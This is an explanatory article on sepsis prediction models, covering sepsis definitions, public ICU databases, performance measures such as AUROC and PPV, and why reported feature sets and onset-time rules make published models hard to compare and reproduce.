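# Feature sets in sepsis prediction studies: why they differ and how to compare and reproduce reported performance

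## Sepsis, prediction models and how their performance is measured

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. In 2021 there were about 166 million cases worldwide and 21.4 million deaths with sepsis, nearly a third of all deaths, according to the GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators (2025) in *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021*. The collaborators estimated deaths from death certificates and hospital data, then calculated cases from the share of hospital patients with sepsis who die. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, still gives 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year.

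Since at least 2010, researchers have used hospital records to build prediction models for sepsis. Such a model takes a patient's measurements and returns the probability that the patient has sepsis or will soon develop it. Its input variables, such as heart rate, are its features (some papers call them predictors). A model's feature set is all of its features, together with how its builders measure and summarise each one.

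The case for early warning of sepsis is that earlier treatment may save lives. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals in New York, where hospitals must follow a sepsis protocol. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences. The risk of death was about three percentage points higher when the blood culture, lactate test and antibiotics were completed at six hours rather than within the first hour. Faster intravenous fluids showed no such association. Because the study was observational, factors other than delay may explain part of the pattern. Seymour and colleagues calculated that, to explain it fully, an unmeasured difference between patients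 would have to be at least twice as common among those treated an hour later and multiply the odds of death by more than 1.35. They also acknowledged that doctors disagree about how much speed matters. According to the review *Sepsis*, the 2026 guideline recommends antibiotics ideally within one hour for septic shock or probable sepsis, and within three hours when sepsis is only possible and the concern persists.

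Whether alerts save lives is a separate question, which a large randomised trial has tested. Prescott and colleagues report that, among the trial's 60,055 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15% after hospitals introduced electronic alerts, staff education and feedback. The alert used a simple bedside rule rather than a trained model. Patients without sepsis also benefited, probably because the alert caught patients who were getting worse for any reason.

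### How researchers decide who had sepsis

To train a model, researchers need past patients labelled as having had sepsis or not, but no test can establish this definitively. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, describe sepsis as a syndrome, a cluster of signs without a gold-standard diagnostic test. Prescott and colleagues advise doctors against ruling it in or out on any single biomarker, and they report that only 10–20% of sepsis patients have a positive blood culture. Doctors judge from the whole picture and often disagree. Giacobbe, Signori and colleagues (2021), in *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning Techniques*, give this poor agreement as a reason why expert opinion cannot simply replace the missing test. Researchers therefore label patients by applying a written rule to their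 records. The onset time is the moment a patient first meets that rule, though studies disagree about which moment that should be.

The older rule rests on the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). A patient has SIRS with at least two of these signs:

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 a minute
- a breathing rate above 20 a minute, or low carbon dioxide in arterial blood
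- a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells

A 1991 conference defined sepsis as infection plus SIRS, and "severe sepsis" as sepsis with failing organs. A 2001 task force kept this concept but lengthened the list of diagnostic signs, producing what is now called Sepsis-2. In 2016 Singer and colleagues dropped SIRS as the test because many hospital patients meet it without ever having an infection, while one in eight intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand with an infection and a newly failing organ did not meet it. Under their definition, Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis when doctors suspect an infection and the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score rises by two points or more. In a general hospital population with suspected infection, about 10% of patients with such a rise die.

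SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 24. These are the measurements it needs:

| Organ system | Measurement | What scores 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes | Below 300 mm Hg |
| Clotting | Platelet count | Below 100,000 per microlitre |
| Liver | Bilirubin | 2.0–5.9 mg/dL |
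| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, and doses of drugs that support the circulation | A low dose of dopamine, or any dose of dobutamine |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, a 3-to-15 rating of consciousness | 10–12 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, and urine output | Creatinine of 2.0–3.4 mg/dL |

The baseline SOFA score is assumed to be zero unless a patient is known to have had earlier organ dysfunction, so a patient who arrives with a SOFA score of 2 already meets the organ dysfunction criterion. Suspicion of infection isn't measured directly, so researchers usually infer it from staff orders for both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid.

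Singer and colleagues also proposed a shorter score, quick SOFA or qSOFA, which needs no laboratory tests. It is positive when a patient has at least two of three signs: a breathing rate of 22 or more breaths per minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or less, and an altered mental state. They intended it to identify infected patients who were likely to do badly, and it misses most cases when used to screen for sepsis. In 221,429 ambulance records that Prescott and colleagues cite, qSOFA identified 23.1% of the patients with sepsis, against 73.1% for NEWS2, a general early-warning score. A 2025 revision of SOFA, SOFA-2, adds newer organ-support drugs and devices, changes some cut-offs and allows substitutes for missing measurements, according to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*.

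### Building a model

Many teams work on public databases of de-identified intensive-care records. MIMIC is the most familiar, and at least ten of the 43 studies that Giacobbe and colleagues tabulate used some version of it. The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022, according to *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*. The eICU Collaborative Research Database pools intensive-care units across the United States, so it is a common choice for testing models on hospitals that were not used to build them (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in sepsis prediction models*). HiRID is a European database with measurements at short intervals. AmsterdamUMCdb holds the records of 20,109 patients from one Dutch university hospital. Williams, Edinburgh and colleagues (2024), in *Application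 of the Sepsis-3 criteria to describe sepsis epidemiology*, call it the first freely accessible European intensive-care database.

From there the work goes roughly as follows.

1. The team chooses its patients. Staff measure an intensive-care patient far more often than a patient on an ordinary ward, so a model for one setting may not suit the other. Exclusions matter as well: Williams and colleagues began with 23,106 Amsterdam admissions and kept 18,221, after dropping the high-dependency unit, stays of under an hour and patients with too few SOFA measurements.
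2. It runs the label over the records. Each patient comes out as septic or not, and each septic patient gets an onset time. Among the studies in Giacobbe's table, some took hospital billing codes as the label, some the treating doctor's daily judgement, and some Sepsis-3.
3. It chooses the features. These may be vital signs, laboratory results, age, drugs or the text of nursing notes. The team also has to decide how to summarise repeated measurements and what to do about missing ones. It may add derived features, which it calculates from recorded values, such as the change in heart rate over six hours.
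4. It sets the prediction horizon, the time between the prediction and the onset it is meant to anticipate. Mou and colleagues give 4 to 24 hours as the usual range. With a six-hour horizon, the model may use only what staff had recorded at least six hours before onset. A longer horizon leaves doctors more time to act and the model less to go on.
5. It trains the model. An algorithm, which may be anything from logistic regression to a neural network, goes through the labelled patients and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as they can.
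6. It tests the model on patients whom the algorithm did not have in training. Those may come from the same hospital, or from another hospital or database altogether, in which case the test is an external validation.

Every one of these choices can move the final score, and only the third concerns the feature set.

### The measures

The figure that studies report most often is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name describes a graph, but the number has a simpler meaning. Take every possible pair of one patient with sepsis and one without, and count the pairs in which the model gave the septic patient the higher probability:

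AUROC = (correctly ranked pairs + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients with sepsis, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three without it. There are six pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The model scores the patient with sepsis higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

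The same method works for any score and any outcome. Singer and colleagues used it to measure how well SOFA and SIRS predict death in hospital among patients with suspected infection. In intensive care, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.74 and SIRS 0.64; outside intensive care, SOFA had 0.79 and SIRS 0.76. The gap between the scores shrank from 0.10 to 0.03 because the patients were different. By comparison, *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that the 2025 revision of SOFA raised its AUROC for mortality from 0.77 to 0.79.

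An AUROC summarizes a model's whole ranking of patients, but a hospital has to choose a threshold above which the model raises an alert. At that threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, which is what a nurse answering the alert cares about. Giacobbe and colleagues argue that comparisons of sepsis models should start from high sensitivity, since a missed case can be fatal, and only then look at specificity. Two models with the same AUROC can differ a good deal in specificity when sensitivity is high.

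PPV depends heavily on how common sepsis is. Take the NEWS2 figures from the ambulance records, a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6%, and apply them to 10,000 patients in two places:

| | Sepsis in 20% of patients | Sepsis in 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (73.1%) | 1,462 | 146 |
| Patients without sepsis | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged (18.4%) | 1,472 | 1,803 |
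| PPV | 1,462 ÷ 2,934 = 50% | 146 ÷ 1,949 = 7.5% |

The score is the same in every column. PPV is lower where sepsis is rare because there are more patients without sepsis to flag by mistake. The actual PPV in the ambulance records was 6.5%, which corresponds to sepsis in about 1.7% of patients. AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, because each pair it compares contains one patient with sepsis and one without.

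The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on the share of patients who have sepsis. The curve plots precision (another name for PPV) against recall (another name for sensitivity) as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it summarizes what share of the model's alarms are correct across levels of sensitivity. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of patients with sepsis, so an AUPRC of 0.30 is poor where that share is 20% and impressive where it is 2%. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the share.

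### Comparability and reproducibility

In one systematic review that Giacobbe and colleagues cite, the best AUROCs for predicting sepsis ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. This range doesn't by itself show that some models are far better than others, because differences in the patients, the sepsis label or the prediction horizon could also explain it.

The choice of sepsis label can make results hard to compare even when the hospital and records are the same. In their main analysis of AmsterdamUMCdb, Williams and colleagues inferred infection from new or stronger antibiotics, at least one of them intravenous, and found sepsis in 45.4% of emergency admissions to intensive care. When they also required a culture sample within 24 hours, the share fell to 20.0%. Both rules are defensible readings of Sepsis-3. If a model kept the sensitivity and specificity in the table above, its PPV would be 77% under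 the first rule and 50% under the second. The real change could be larger or smaller, because a new label also changes which predictions count as correct, but a reader who saw only the two PPVs would probably attribute the difference to something other than the label.

A model or label is reproducible if other people can rebuild it from what was published and get the same result. For the Amsterdam study, "we applied Sepsis-3" would not have been enough information to do this. The hospital gives intensive-care patients the antibiotic cefotaxime for their first four days as a precaution, and doctors who suspect an infection in that time switch to a similar drug, ceftriaxone. Williams and colleagues therefore ignored cefotaxime in the first four days, along with several other drugs that the hospital gives routinely after surgery. Without these exclusions, many patients who received precautionary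 drugs would be counted as having a suspected infection. *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* documents the code, which the team released, so anyone with access to the database can run the same rules and check the count of 6,312 sepsis episodes. The same rules might not identify sepsis correctly in Boston's records, because the cefotaxime rule is based on the practice of one Dutch hospital.

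## Listing the features of published models and why they differ

Describing a model's inputs as "vital signs and laboratory values" is as incomplete as saying only that the team applied Sepsis-3. To rebuild the model, or to decide whether its AUROC can be compared with another model's, a reader needs a list of its features. For each feature, the list should give the variable, how staff or machines measure it, the time window and summary the model uses, and what happens when the value is missing.

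### The four levels of an inventory

Two published systems show how much can go unnoticed at each level. The Sepsis ImmunoScore is software that estimates whether a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. In April 2024 it became the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to be authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) lists the ImmunoScore's inputs in a single table. COMPOSER is a neural network from the University of California San Diego that recalculates a patient's risk every hour. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER's inputs in the methods section.

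| Level | Sepsis ImmunoScore | COMPOSER (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | 22: age, six vital signs, 15 blood tests | 40: eight vital signs, 26 laboratory values, six "demographic" variables |
| Measurement | Vital signs from the patient's record; standard blood count and chemistry panels; separate tests for procalcitonin, C-reactive protein and lactate | Vital signs and laboratory results as two university hospitals recorded them |
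| Window and summary | Lowest or highest vital sign of the past 6 hours; latest blood result of the past 24 hours | Median of each hour, the trend, and the time since the last measurement |
| Missing values | No score if any of 12 inputs is missing; the software estimates the other 10 | The last value, with less weight as it ages; the average where no value exists yet |

Each variable's entry must be specific enough that two readers would pick the same column in a hospital database. Labels for groups of variables can be misleading. For example, COMPOSER has six variables labeled demographic, but only age and gender describe the patient. The other four are markers for medical and surgical intensive-care units (one each) and the lengths of the hospital and intensive-care stays.

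Measurement means the device, sample or test that produced a value. COMPOSER uses oxygen saturation from both a pulse oximeter and arterial blood, so "oxygen saturation" alone would not identify either input. The ImmunoScore paper's table and text disagree about which inputs are mandatory. The table includes blood oxygen saturation, but the text instead gives inspired oxygen percentage, the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes, which mostly reflects treatment. The text also omits temperature. The table is probably right, because it lists twelve mandatory inputs and the text mentions ten remaining inputs, which add up to the full 22. A team that rebuilt the software from the text alone would therefore probably use the wrong inputs.

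The time window and summary statistic can change an input's value considerably. Suppose a nurse records systolic pressures of 124, 92 and 110 between one and two o'clock and 112 at ten past two, and both models run at half past two. ImmunoScore takes the lowest reading of the past six hours, 92, which is low. COMPOSER takes the median of the current hour, 112, which is fairly ordinary. Both papers list systolic blood pressure as an input.

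The rule for handling missing values can also decide which patients enter the study. ImmunoScore gives no result when a mandatory input is missing, so its published accuracy covers only patients who had all twelve. Other teams also exclude patients with missing values. Desautels and colleagues, for instance, kept only intensive-care patients with at least one reading of every variable in their model. If a team with such a rule adds lactate to its list, it drops every patient whose doctors did not order a lactate test, and those who remain are likely to be the ones doctors were already worried about. Comparing the new version with the earlier one then no longer measures the value of lactate, because the patients have changed along with the feature set.

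COMPOSER keeps such patients and fills the gaps. It carries the last value forward and multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with age:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number that the training algorithm learns separately for each variable. A fresh measurement has a weight of 1. With α at 1, its starting value in training, a day-old result has a weight of 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. Because the team had rescaled every variable to give the average patient a value of zero, an ageing result drifts towards the average. The team wanted the network to use a measurement's age without learning from how often staff measure a patient, which varies between hospitals. Someone who used the same 40 variables but carried old values forward at full weight would have a different model.

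### What the reviews counted

Few papers give enough detail for an inventory this thorough. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, searched the literature up to July 2020 and found 22 peer-reviewed studies that used machine learning to predict the onset of sepsis in adult intensive-care patients. Twenty-one of the models used vital signs, 13 used laboratory values, 12 used demographic details and four used patients' other illnesses. The number of variables ranged from 2 to 119, and four studies did not report it. Only two teams released the code for their analysis and their sepsis label. Both used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database that researchers can obtain by accepting its terms, so outsiders can trace every feature in those two models back to its column, but they have only the published descriptions of the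 other 20.

The models also shared few predictors. Hassan, Slight and colleagues (2021) reviewed 17 studies that predicted infection and subsequent sepsis in any part of the hospital, and counted 194 different predictors, with an average of 13 per study. That makes about 221 entries in total, so on average each predictor appeared in little more than one study. Some of this spread may come from teams using different names for the same quantity, but age, heart rate and blood pressure were among the common predictors, so the rest overlapped even less.

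By September 2026 the range was wider. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies from intensive care, emergency departments and wards in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*. The models used between 6 and 451 variables each.

The two ends of this range probably count different things. *A scoping review of machine learning for sepsis prediction* (Bomrah, Uddin and colleagues, 2024) gives 451 as the feature count of a model by Duan and colleagues, which is also among Lee's 34 studies. Duan's team extracted these features from the records of only 282 patients, and they include statistical summaries and clinical scores. With more features than patients, an algorithm can usually find some combination that fits the training labels by chance, so the count doesn't measure how much information the model has about a patient. The 6 is very likely the model by Barton and colleagues,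 who used six vital signs.

The same confusion affects individual entries. Moor and colleagues list 30 variables, all vital signs, for InSight, the model by Mao and colleagues. Yet *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning*, a later review, reports that the model uses only six vital signs, and Shashikumar and colleagues used six when they rebuilt it as a benchmark for COMPOSER: systolic and diastolic pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and temperature. The most plausible explanation is that Mao's team calculated five values from each of the six vital signs and that Moor's list counts these 30 derived features. The list gives 6 variables for Barton's model and 30 for Mao's, although both seem to have started from six vital signs.

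| Model | One count | Another count | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSight, Mao and colleagues | 30 (Moor and colleagues) | 6 (Shashikumar and colleagues) | Derived features against variables |
| Scherpf and colleagues | 10 (Moor and colleagues) | 101 (Bomrah and colleagues) | Variables against derived features |
| COMPOSER | 40 variables, expanded to 108 features (Shashikumar and colleagues) | 108 features, cut to 40 (Bomrah and colleagues) | The review has the two numbers in reverse order |

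The smallest count in Moor's review, 2 variables, is also doubtful because that study used vital signs, demographics, other illnesses and clinical context. The count probably includes only the signals that the team followed over time.

Feature counts can be unclear even in a model's original paper. Shashikumar and colleagues report 108 features for COMPOSER, made up of 102 for the 34 changing variables and their trends, 34 for the times since the last measurement and 6 for the demographic variables. Those parts add up to 142. The total is 108 if the 102 already includes the times since the last measurement, so that each changing variable contributes its value, its trend and that time. The paper's equations support this reading, since the first layer of the network takes 68 inputs, which matches 34 values and 34 trends. However, the team also calculated a baseline for each variable, its mean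 over the previous 72 hours, and including 34 baselines would bring the total to 142. Bomrah's list of the model's most important features includes baseline white cell count and baseline heart rate, so an outsider cannot be sure whether the baselines are inputs. It is therefore useful to record both the number of variables and the number of features made from them for every model, and to check that the second follows from the first.

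### Two models with an AUROC of 0.88

In Moor's review, Barton and colleagues used 6 variables, and *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* (Kaji, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 119. Both studies reached an AUROC of 0.88. Almost everything else about them also differs, so the equal AUROCs don't show that the other 113 variables add nothing.

| | Barton and colleagues | Kaji and colleagues |
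|---|---|---|
| Features | 6 vital signs | 119 variables: vital signs, laboratory values, drugs, demographic details |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Label | Sepsis-3 | SIRS criteria plus a billing code for infection |
| Share with sepsis | 3.3% | 63.6% |
| Prediction horizon | None (at onset) | The next day |
| Patients | Adult inpatients in MIMIC-III and at a San Francisco university hospital | Intensive-care stays of two days or more in MIMIC-III |
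| Algorithm | Boosted decision trees | Recurrent neural network, which processes the days in sequence |

Any of these differences could raise or lower the AUROC. The 119 variables may help a great deal, and Kaji's team might not have reached 0.88 a day ahead with only six vital signs. It's also possible that the extra variables help little and the broader label made the task easier. A daily forecast may also include patients who already had sepsis the day before, and those are easy to get right. Readers can't tell from the two papers which explanation is correct, because neither team ran the other's feature set on its own patients.

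Despite the equal AUROCs, the models' alarms would also perform differently, since PPV depends on how common sepsis is. If each model had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, about what an AUROC of 0.88 allows, the PPV would be 12% among Barton's patients and 87% among Kaji's.

### What a pooled AUROC can and cannot show

Pooling 34 studies might settle what two studies cannot. Moor and colleagues did not pool results because they thought the studies differed too much. Lee and colleagues did, and calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983.

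The confidence interval gives the range in which the mean AUROC of studies like these probably lies, and it narrows as more studies are added. The prediction interval gives the range for a comparable model in a new setting, where its true AUROC should fall between 0.660 and 0.983 about 95% of the time. More studies would not narrow this interval much, because most of its width comes from real differences between settings.

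The calculation is short enough to follow. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so Lee and colleagues first convert each one to a scale without limits, its logit:

logit = ln(AUROC ÷ (1 − AUROC))

On that scale the pooled value is 2.35. The variance between studies is 0.665, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82, and the small uncertainty of the mean raises this to 0.83. For 34 studies, the interval extends about 2.03 standard deviations to each side, from 0.67 to 4.03, which corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.98. A model at the lower end ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it about 66% of the time, compared with about 98% at the upper end. Lee and colleagues also report that 99.98% of the variation in the results reflects differences between the studies rather than chance within them. This share is high partly because studies with tens of thousands of patients leave little room for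 chance.

The average still does not measure how much the features contribute, because each study supplies a single AUROC that reflects its feature set, patients, label, horizon and algorithm together. When a study tried several models, the reviewers used its main one or the best of the clinically relevant ones. They then split the studies by prediction window, publication year, dataset and sample size, but not by feature set. Splitting by number of features would hardly have helped, because some counts refer to vital signs and others to calculated features. Models with many features also tend to come from settings with rich records, so such a split would mix the effect of the features with the effect of the setting.

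One of the splits they did make shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The 22 studies that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead had a pooled AUROC of 0.926, and the eight with shorter horizons had 0.894. Moor and colleagues note that prediction within a single study usually gets easier as onset approaches, so the higher AUROC at longer horizons probably comes from other differences between the two groups of studies. Lee and colleagues warn against reading anything into the gap, and the intervals overlap widely. A pooled gap of the same size between large and small feature sets would call for the same caution.

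Some of the studies also share patients. Nine of the 34 used MIMIC-III, four used MIMIC-IV and three used data from a 2019 competition. When Lee and colleagues kept only one report from each family of public datasets, 22 remained, and the pooled AUROC moved only to 0.923, with a prediction interval of 0.683 to 0.985. The repeated patients therefore explain little of the spread.

The conditions given in the reviews are also uncertain. At least four studies appear in both Moor's and Lee's tables, and the two teams disagree about the prediction horizon of every one.

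| Study | In Moor and colleagues (2021) | In Lee and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues | Sepsis-3, at onset, AUROC 0.88 | Sepsis-3, 24 hours ahead, AUROC 0.880 |
| Desautels and colleagues | Sepsis-3, at onset, AUROC 0.88 | Sepsis-3, 4 hours ahead, AUROC 0.880 |
| Kam and Kim | Sepsis-2 type, at onset, AUROC 0.99 | Sepsis-3, 2 hours ahead, AUROC 0.929 |
| Scherpf and colleagues | Sepsis-2 type, 3 hours ahead, AUROC 0.81 | Sepsis-3, 12 hours ahead, AUROC 0.810 |

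We can't learn much about features from Barton's 0.88 if it is unclear whether the model reached it at onset or a day earlier. Lee and colleagues also report that 32 of their 34 studies used Sepsis-3, which would make the labels nearly uniform. However, Moor classifies two of those 32 as Sepsis-2 types (see the table above), and another dates from 2015, the year before Sepsis-3 was introduced. Reviews are useful for finding studies, but the entries in an inventory are better taken from the original paper, its supplement and any available code.

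### Why the feature sets differ

The differences are not arbitrary, and a reader who knows where they come from can often predict them.

The features a study can use depend on the care setting. An intensive-care study by Maximiliano Mollura and colleagues, included in Bomrah's review, used features such as the variability of pulse arrival time, the delay between a heartbeat and the arrival of its pulse elsewhere in the body. Those features require a continuous recording from a bedside monitor. On an ordinary ward, where staff measure patients less often, most of these features would be missing. Shashikumar and colleagues left wards out of COMPOSER's development for lack of data, and they say the model is not optimised for wards. The available features also depend on the kind of patient. The most common predictors in Hassan's review include whether surgery was open or minimally invasive and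 whether the patient's haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, was below 30% before the operation. Neither applies to someone who arrives in an emergency department with pneumonia.

The database limits the variables a model can use, but researchers can calculate any number of features from them. The organisers of the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, an open competition in sepsis prediction, supplied all the teams with the same 40 variables. According to Bomrah and colleagues, four of the teams used 14, 25, 82 and 168 features. The larger sets contain calculated features, such as markers for missing measurements and changes over time. Shashikumar and colleagues later used the same 40 variables for COMPOSER, partly because both of their hospitals recorded them. A model that has to work in two hospitals can use only the variables that both record, so a feature may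 be missing from a list for reasons unrelated to its medical value.

The largest differences come from what each model was designed for. InSight's developers wanted a model that could run almost anywhere. In *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, Desautels and colleagues (2016) limited its inputs to what common monitors and a simple examination provide, and they noted that a team could retrain it on whatever data a given hospital has. That flexibility probably explains why InSight uses 8 variables in their study, 9 in an earlier study by Calvert and colleagues and 30 in Mao's, each on different data. "InSight" is closer to the name of a method than of a model, so an AUROC reported for it is hard to interpret without the feature list. Steinbach and colleagues (2024), whose study of about 1.4 million cases is one of the larger ones in Lee's review, instead built their model on the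 complete blood count, a cheap test that many hospital patients have anyway.

ImmunoScore, by contrast, requires two blood markers that routine care does not supply, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, which rise with infection or inflammation. An outside laboratory measured both for the study. Procalcitonin had the most influence on the score of all 22 inputs, ahead of breathing rate and systolic pressure. The model's AUROC was 0.81 in hospitals that had played no part in its development. Requiring these markers suits a model meant to help doctors with patients for whom they have already ordered a blood culture. Using it for hourly surveillance of everyone in a hospital would mean procalcitonin tests for thousands of patients without an infection. There is some evidence that such markers improve prediction. In a study summarised in *Recent advances in the biosensing platforms for sepsis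 diagnosis*, Taneja and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.81 with six blood markers and hospital records together, and 0.75 with the records alone.

COMPOSER's developers intended it for surveillance, and its feature list has grown. The 2021 version had 40 variables. In January 2024 the university's news release, *Study: AI Surveillance Tool Successfully Helps to Predict Sepsis, Saves Lives*, put the number at more than 150, including current medications and medical history. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a 2025 paper that adds a language model for uncertain cases, also lists medications and other illnesses among COMPOSER's inputs. Part of the increase may again come from counting each drug and each diagnosis as a separate variable, but the 2021 list included no drugs or diagnoses at all.

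The change matters to anyone who cites the model's results. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on COMPOSER's alerts in two emergency departments. In the five months after the alerts began, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the team's statistical model had projected without the alerts. For the model's accuracy, the paper cites the 2021 study, which reports AUROCs between 0.925 and 0.953 for a version with 40 variables. Readers may well attribute those figures to the version with more than 150. The inventory should therefore include a version or date for each model, because the feature set can change while the name stays the same.

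The selection method can change the list even when the setting, the database and the purpose stay the same. In one of the studies that Bomrah and colleagues review, Jevier Enrique Camacho-Cogollo and colleagues applied three filters to 913 candidate features in MIMIC-III. A filter scores each feature by how well it separates patients with sepsis from those without, and keeps the features above a cut-off. Information gain measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. The Gini method measures how cleanly a split on the feature divides the two groups. Relief compares each patient with similar patients and gives higher scores to features that differ between septic and non-septic neighbours. With a cut-off of 0.0020, information gain kept 75 features, Gini 47 and Relief 76. The three scores are on different scales, so the same cut-off is not equally strict for each, which may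 explain some of the difference in counts.

Other selection methods produce different lists. A wrapper method retrains the model on different subsets of features and keeps the subset that performs best. An embedded method, such as the lasso, selects features during training. The lasso penalises large coefficients, which reduces many of them to zero. Rishikesan Kamaleswaran and colleagues, whose study included liver-transplant patients, started from 311 features and ended with 12 under the lasso, 22 under a wrapper method that repeatedly drops the weakest feature, and 52 under ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. When many features carry overlapping information, such as the mean, median and minimum of a patient's blood pressure, several quite different lists can work about equally well. A feature's absence from a final list is therefore weak evidence that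 it has no predictive value.

Bomrah and colleagues conclude that feature extraction, in which a team or an algorithm creates new features from the recorded ones, clearly outperforms feature selection. But in their comparison, the best AUROC is 0.94 for both extraction and embedded selection, 0.92 for filters, and 0.85 for wrappers. These results come from different studies with different patients and labels, so the ranking has the same weakness as the comparison of Barton with Kaji.

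Some teams have clinicians choose the features instead of an algorithm. For a model at Severance Hospital in Seoul, two intensive-care specialists picked 19 features that general intensive-care units measure routinely: six vital signs, 11 laboratory tests, the Glasgow Coma Scale and age, according to *Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records*. The same 19 were used to predict sepsis, death and acute kidney injury, which suggests that the specialists chose them more for general usefulness than for any special connection with sepsis. Such a list is easy for others to reproduce because it doesn't depend on the quirks of one set of training data, but it may miss features that an algorithm would have found.

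Commercial secrecy can prevent readers from listing a model's features. Lee's review includes an emergency triage model by Ivanov and colleagues that used data from 16 hospitals, and the reviewers note that its proprietary setting may limit comparison. Shashikumar and colleagues met this problem when they compared COMPOSER with the sepsis model of Epic, a supplier of hospital record software. They retrained their other benchmark models on their own patients with their own Sepsis-3 label. For Epic's model they had only the risk scores the software had produced at one hospital, so they could compare the alarms but could not retrain the model or change its features.

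## Fixing the definition and timing of sepsis before comparing features

The shared label in Shashikumar's benchmark tests matters as much as the list of features, because AUROC measures how well a model's ranking agrees with a label, and each team defines its own label. The definition determines which patients count as septic and how much of each patient's record a model may use. It often also determines who stays in the study, since many teams exclude patients whose sepsis began soon after admission.

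A later onset time alone can therefore raise an AUROC, with no extra variables at all.

### Building an onset time

Singer and colleagues defined sepsis but not when it starts, so prediction studies have to derive the onset time from the records. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe step by step how they did this on MIMIC-III in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*.

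1. They listed each patient's antibiotics. Repeated doses of one drug belonged to the same course if no more than two days separated them, and only the start of a course counted. The patient also had to receive at least two doses of any antibiotic within 96 hours, which removed single preventive doses.
2. They paired antibiotics with blood cultures. If the antibiotic came first, staff had to take the culture within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours. The earlier event of the pair gave the time of suspected infection.
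3. They looked for organ dysfunction in a window around that time, in the main analysis from 24 hours before it to 12 hours after. Organ dysfunction began when the SOFA score first stood two points above its initial value.
4. They chose the onset. It can be the time of organ dysfunction, the time of suspicion, or the earlier of the two, and published models use all three.

Two hypothetical patients illustrate how much the last step matters. For both, staff take a blood culture at hour 30 and start antibiotics at hour 33. Patient A's SOFA score rises by two points at hour 22, and patient B's at hour 38.

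| Onset rule | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Organ dysfunction | Hour 22 | Hour 38 |
| Suspicion | Hour 30 | Hour 30 |
| Earlier event | Hour 22 | Hour 30 |

With a six-hour horizon, the prediction for patient A is due by hour 16 under the organ-dysfunction rule, but only by hour 24 under the suspicion rule. By hour 24 the records already contain whatever raised the SOFA score at hour 22, such as a falling platelet count. A feature set that includes platelets would look more useful under the suspicion rule only because the model's input includes data from later in the illness.

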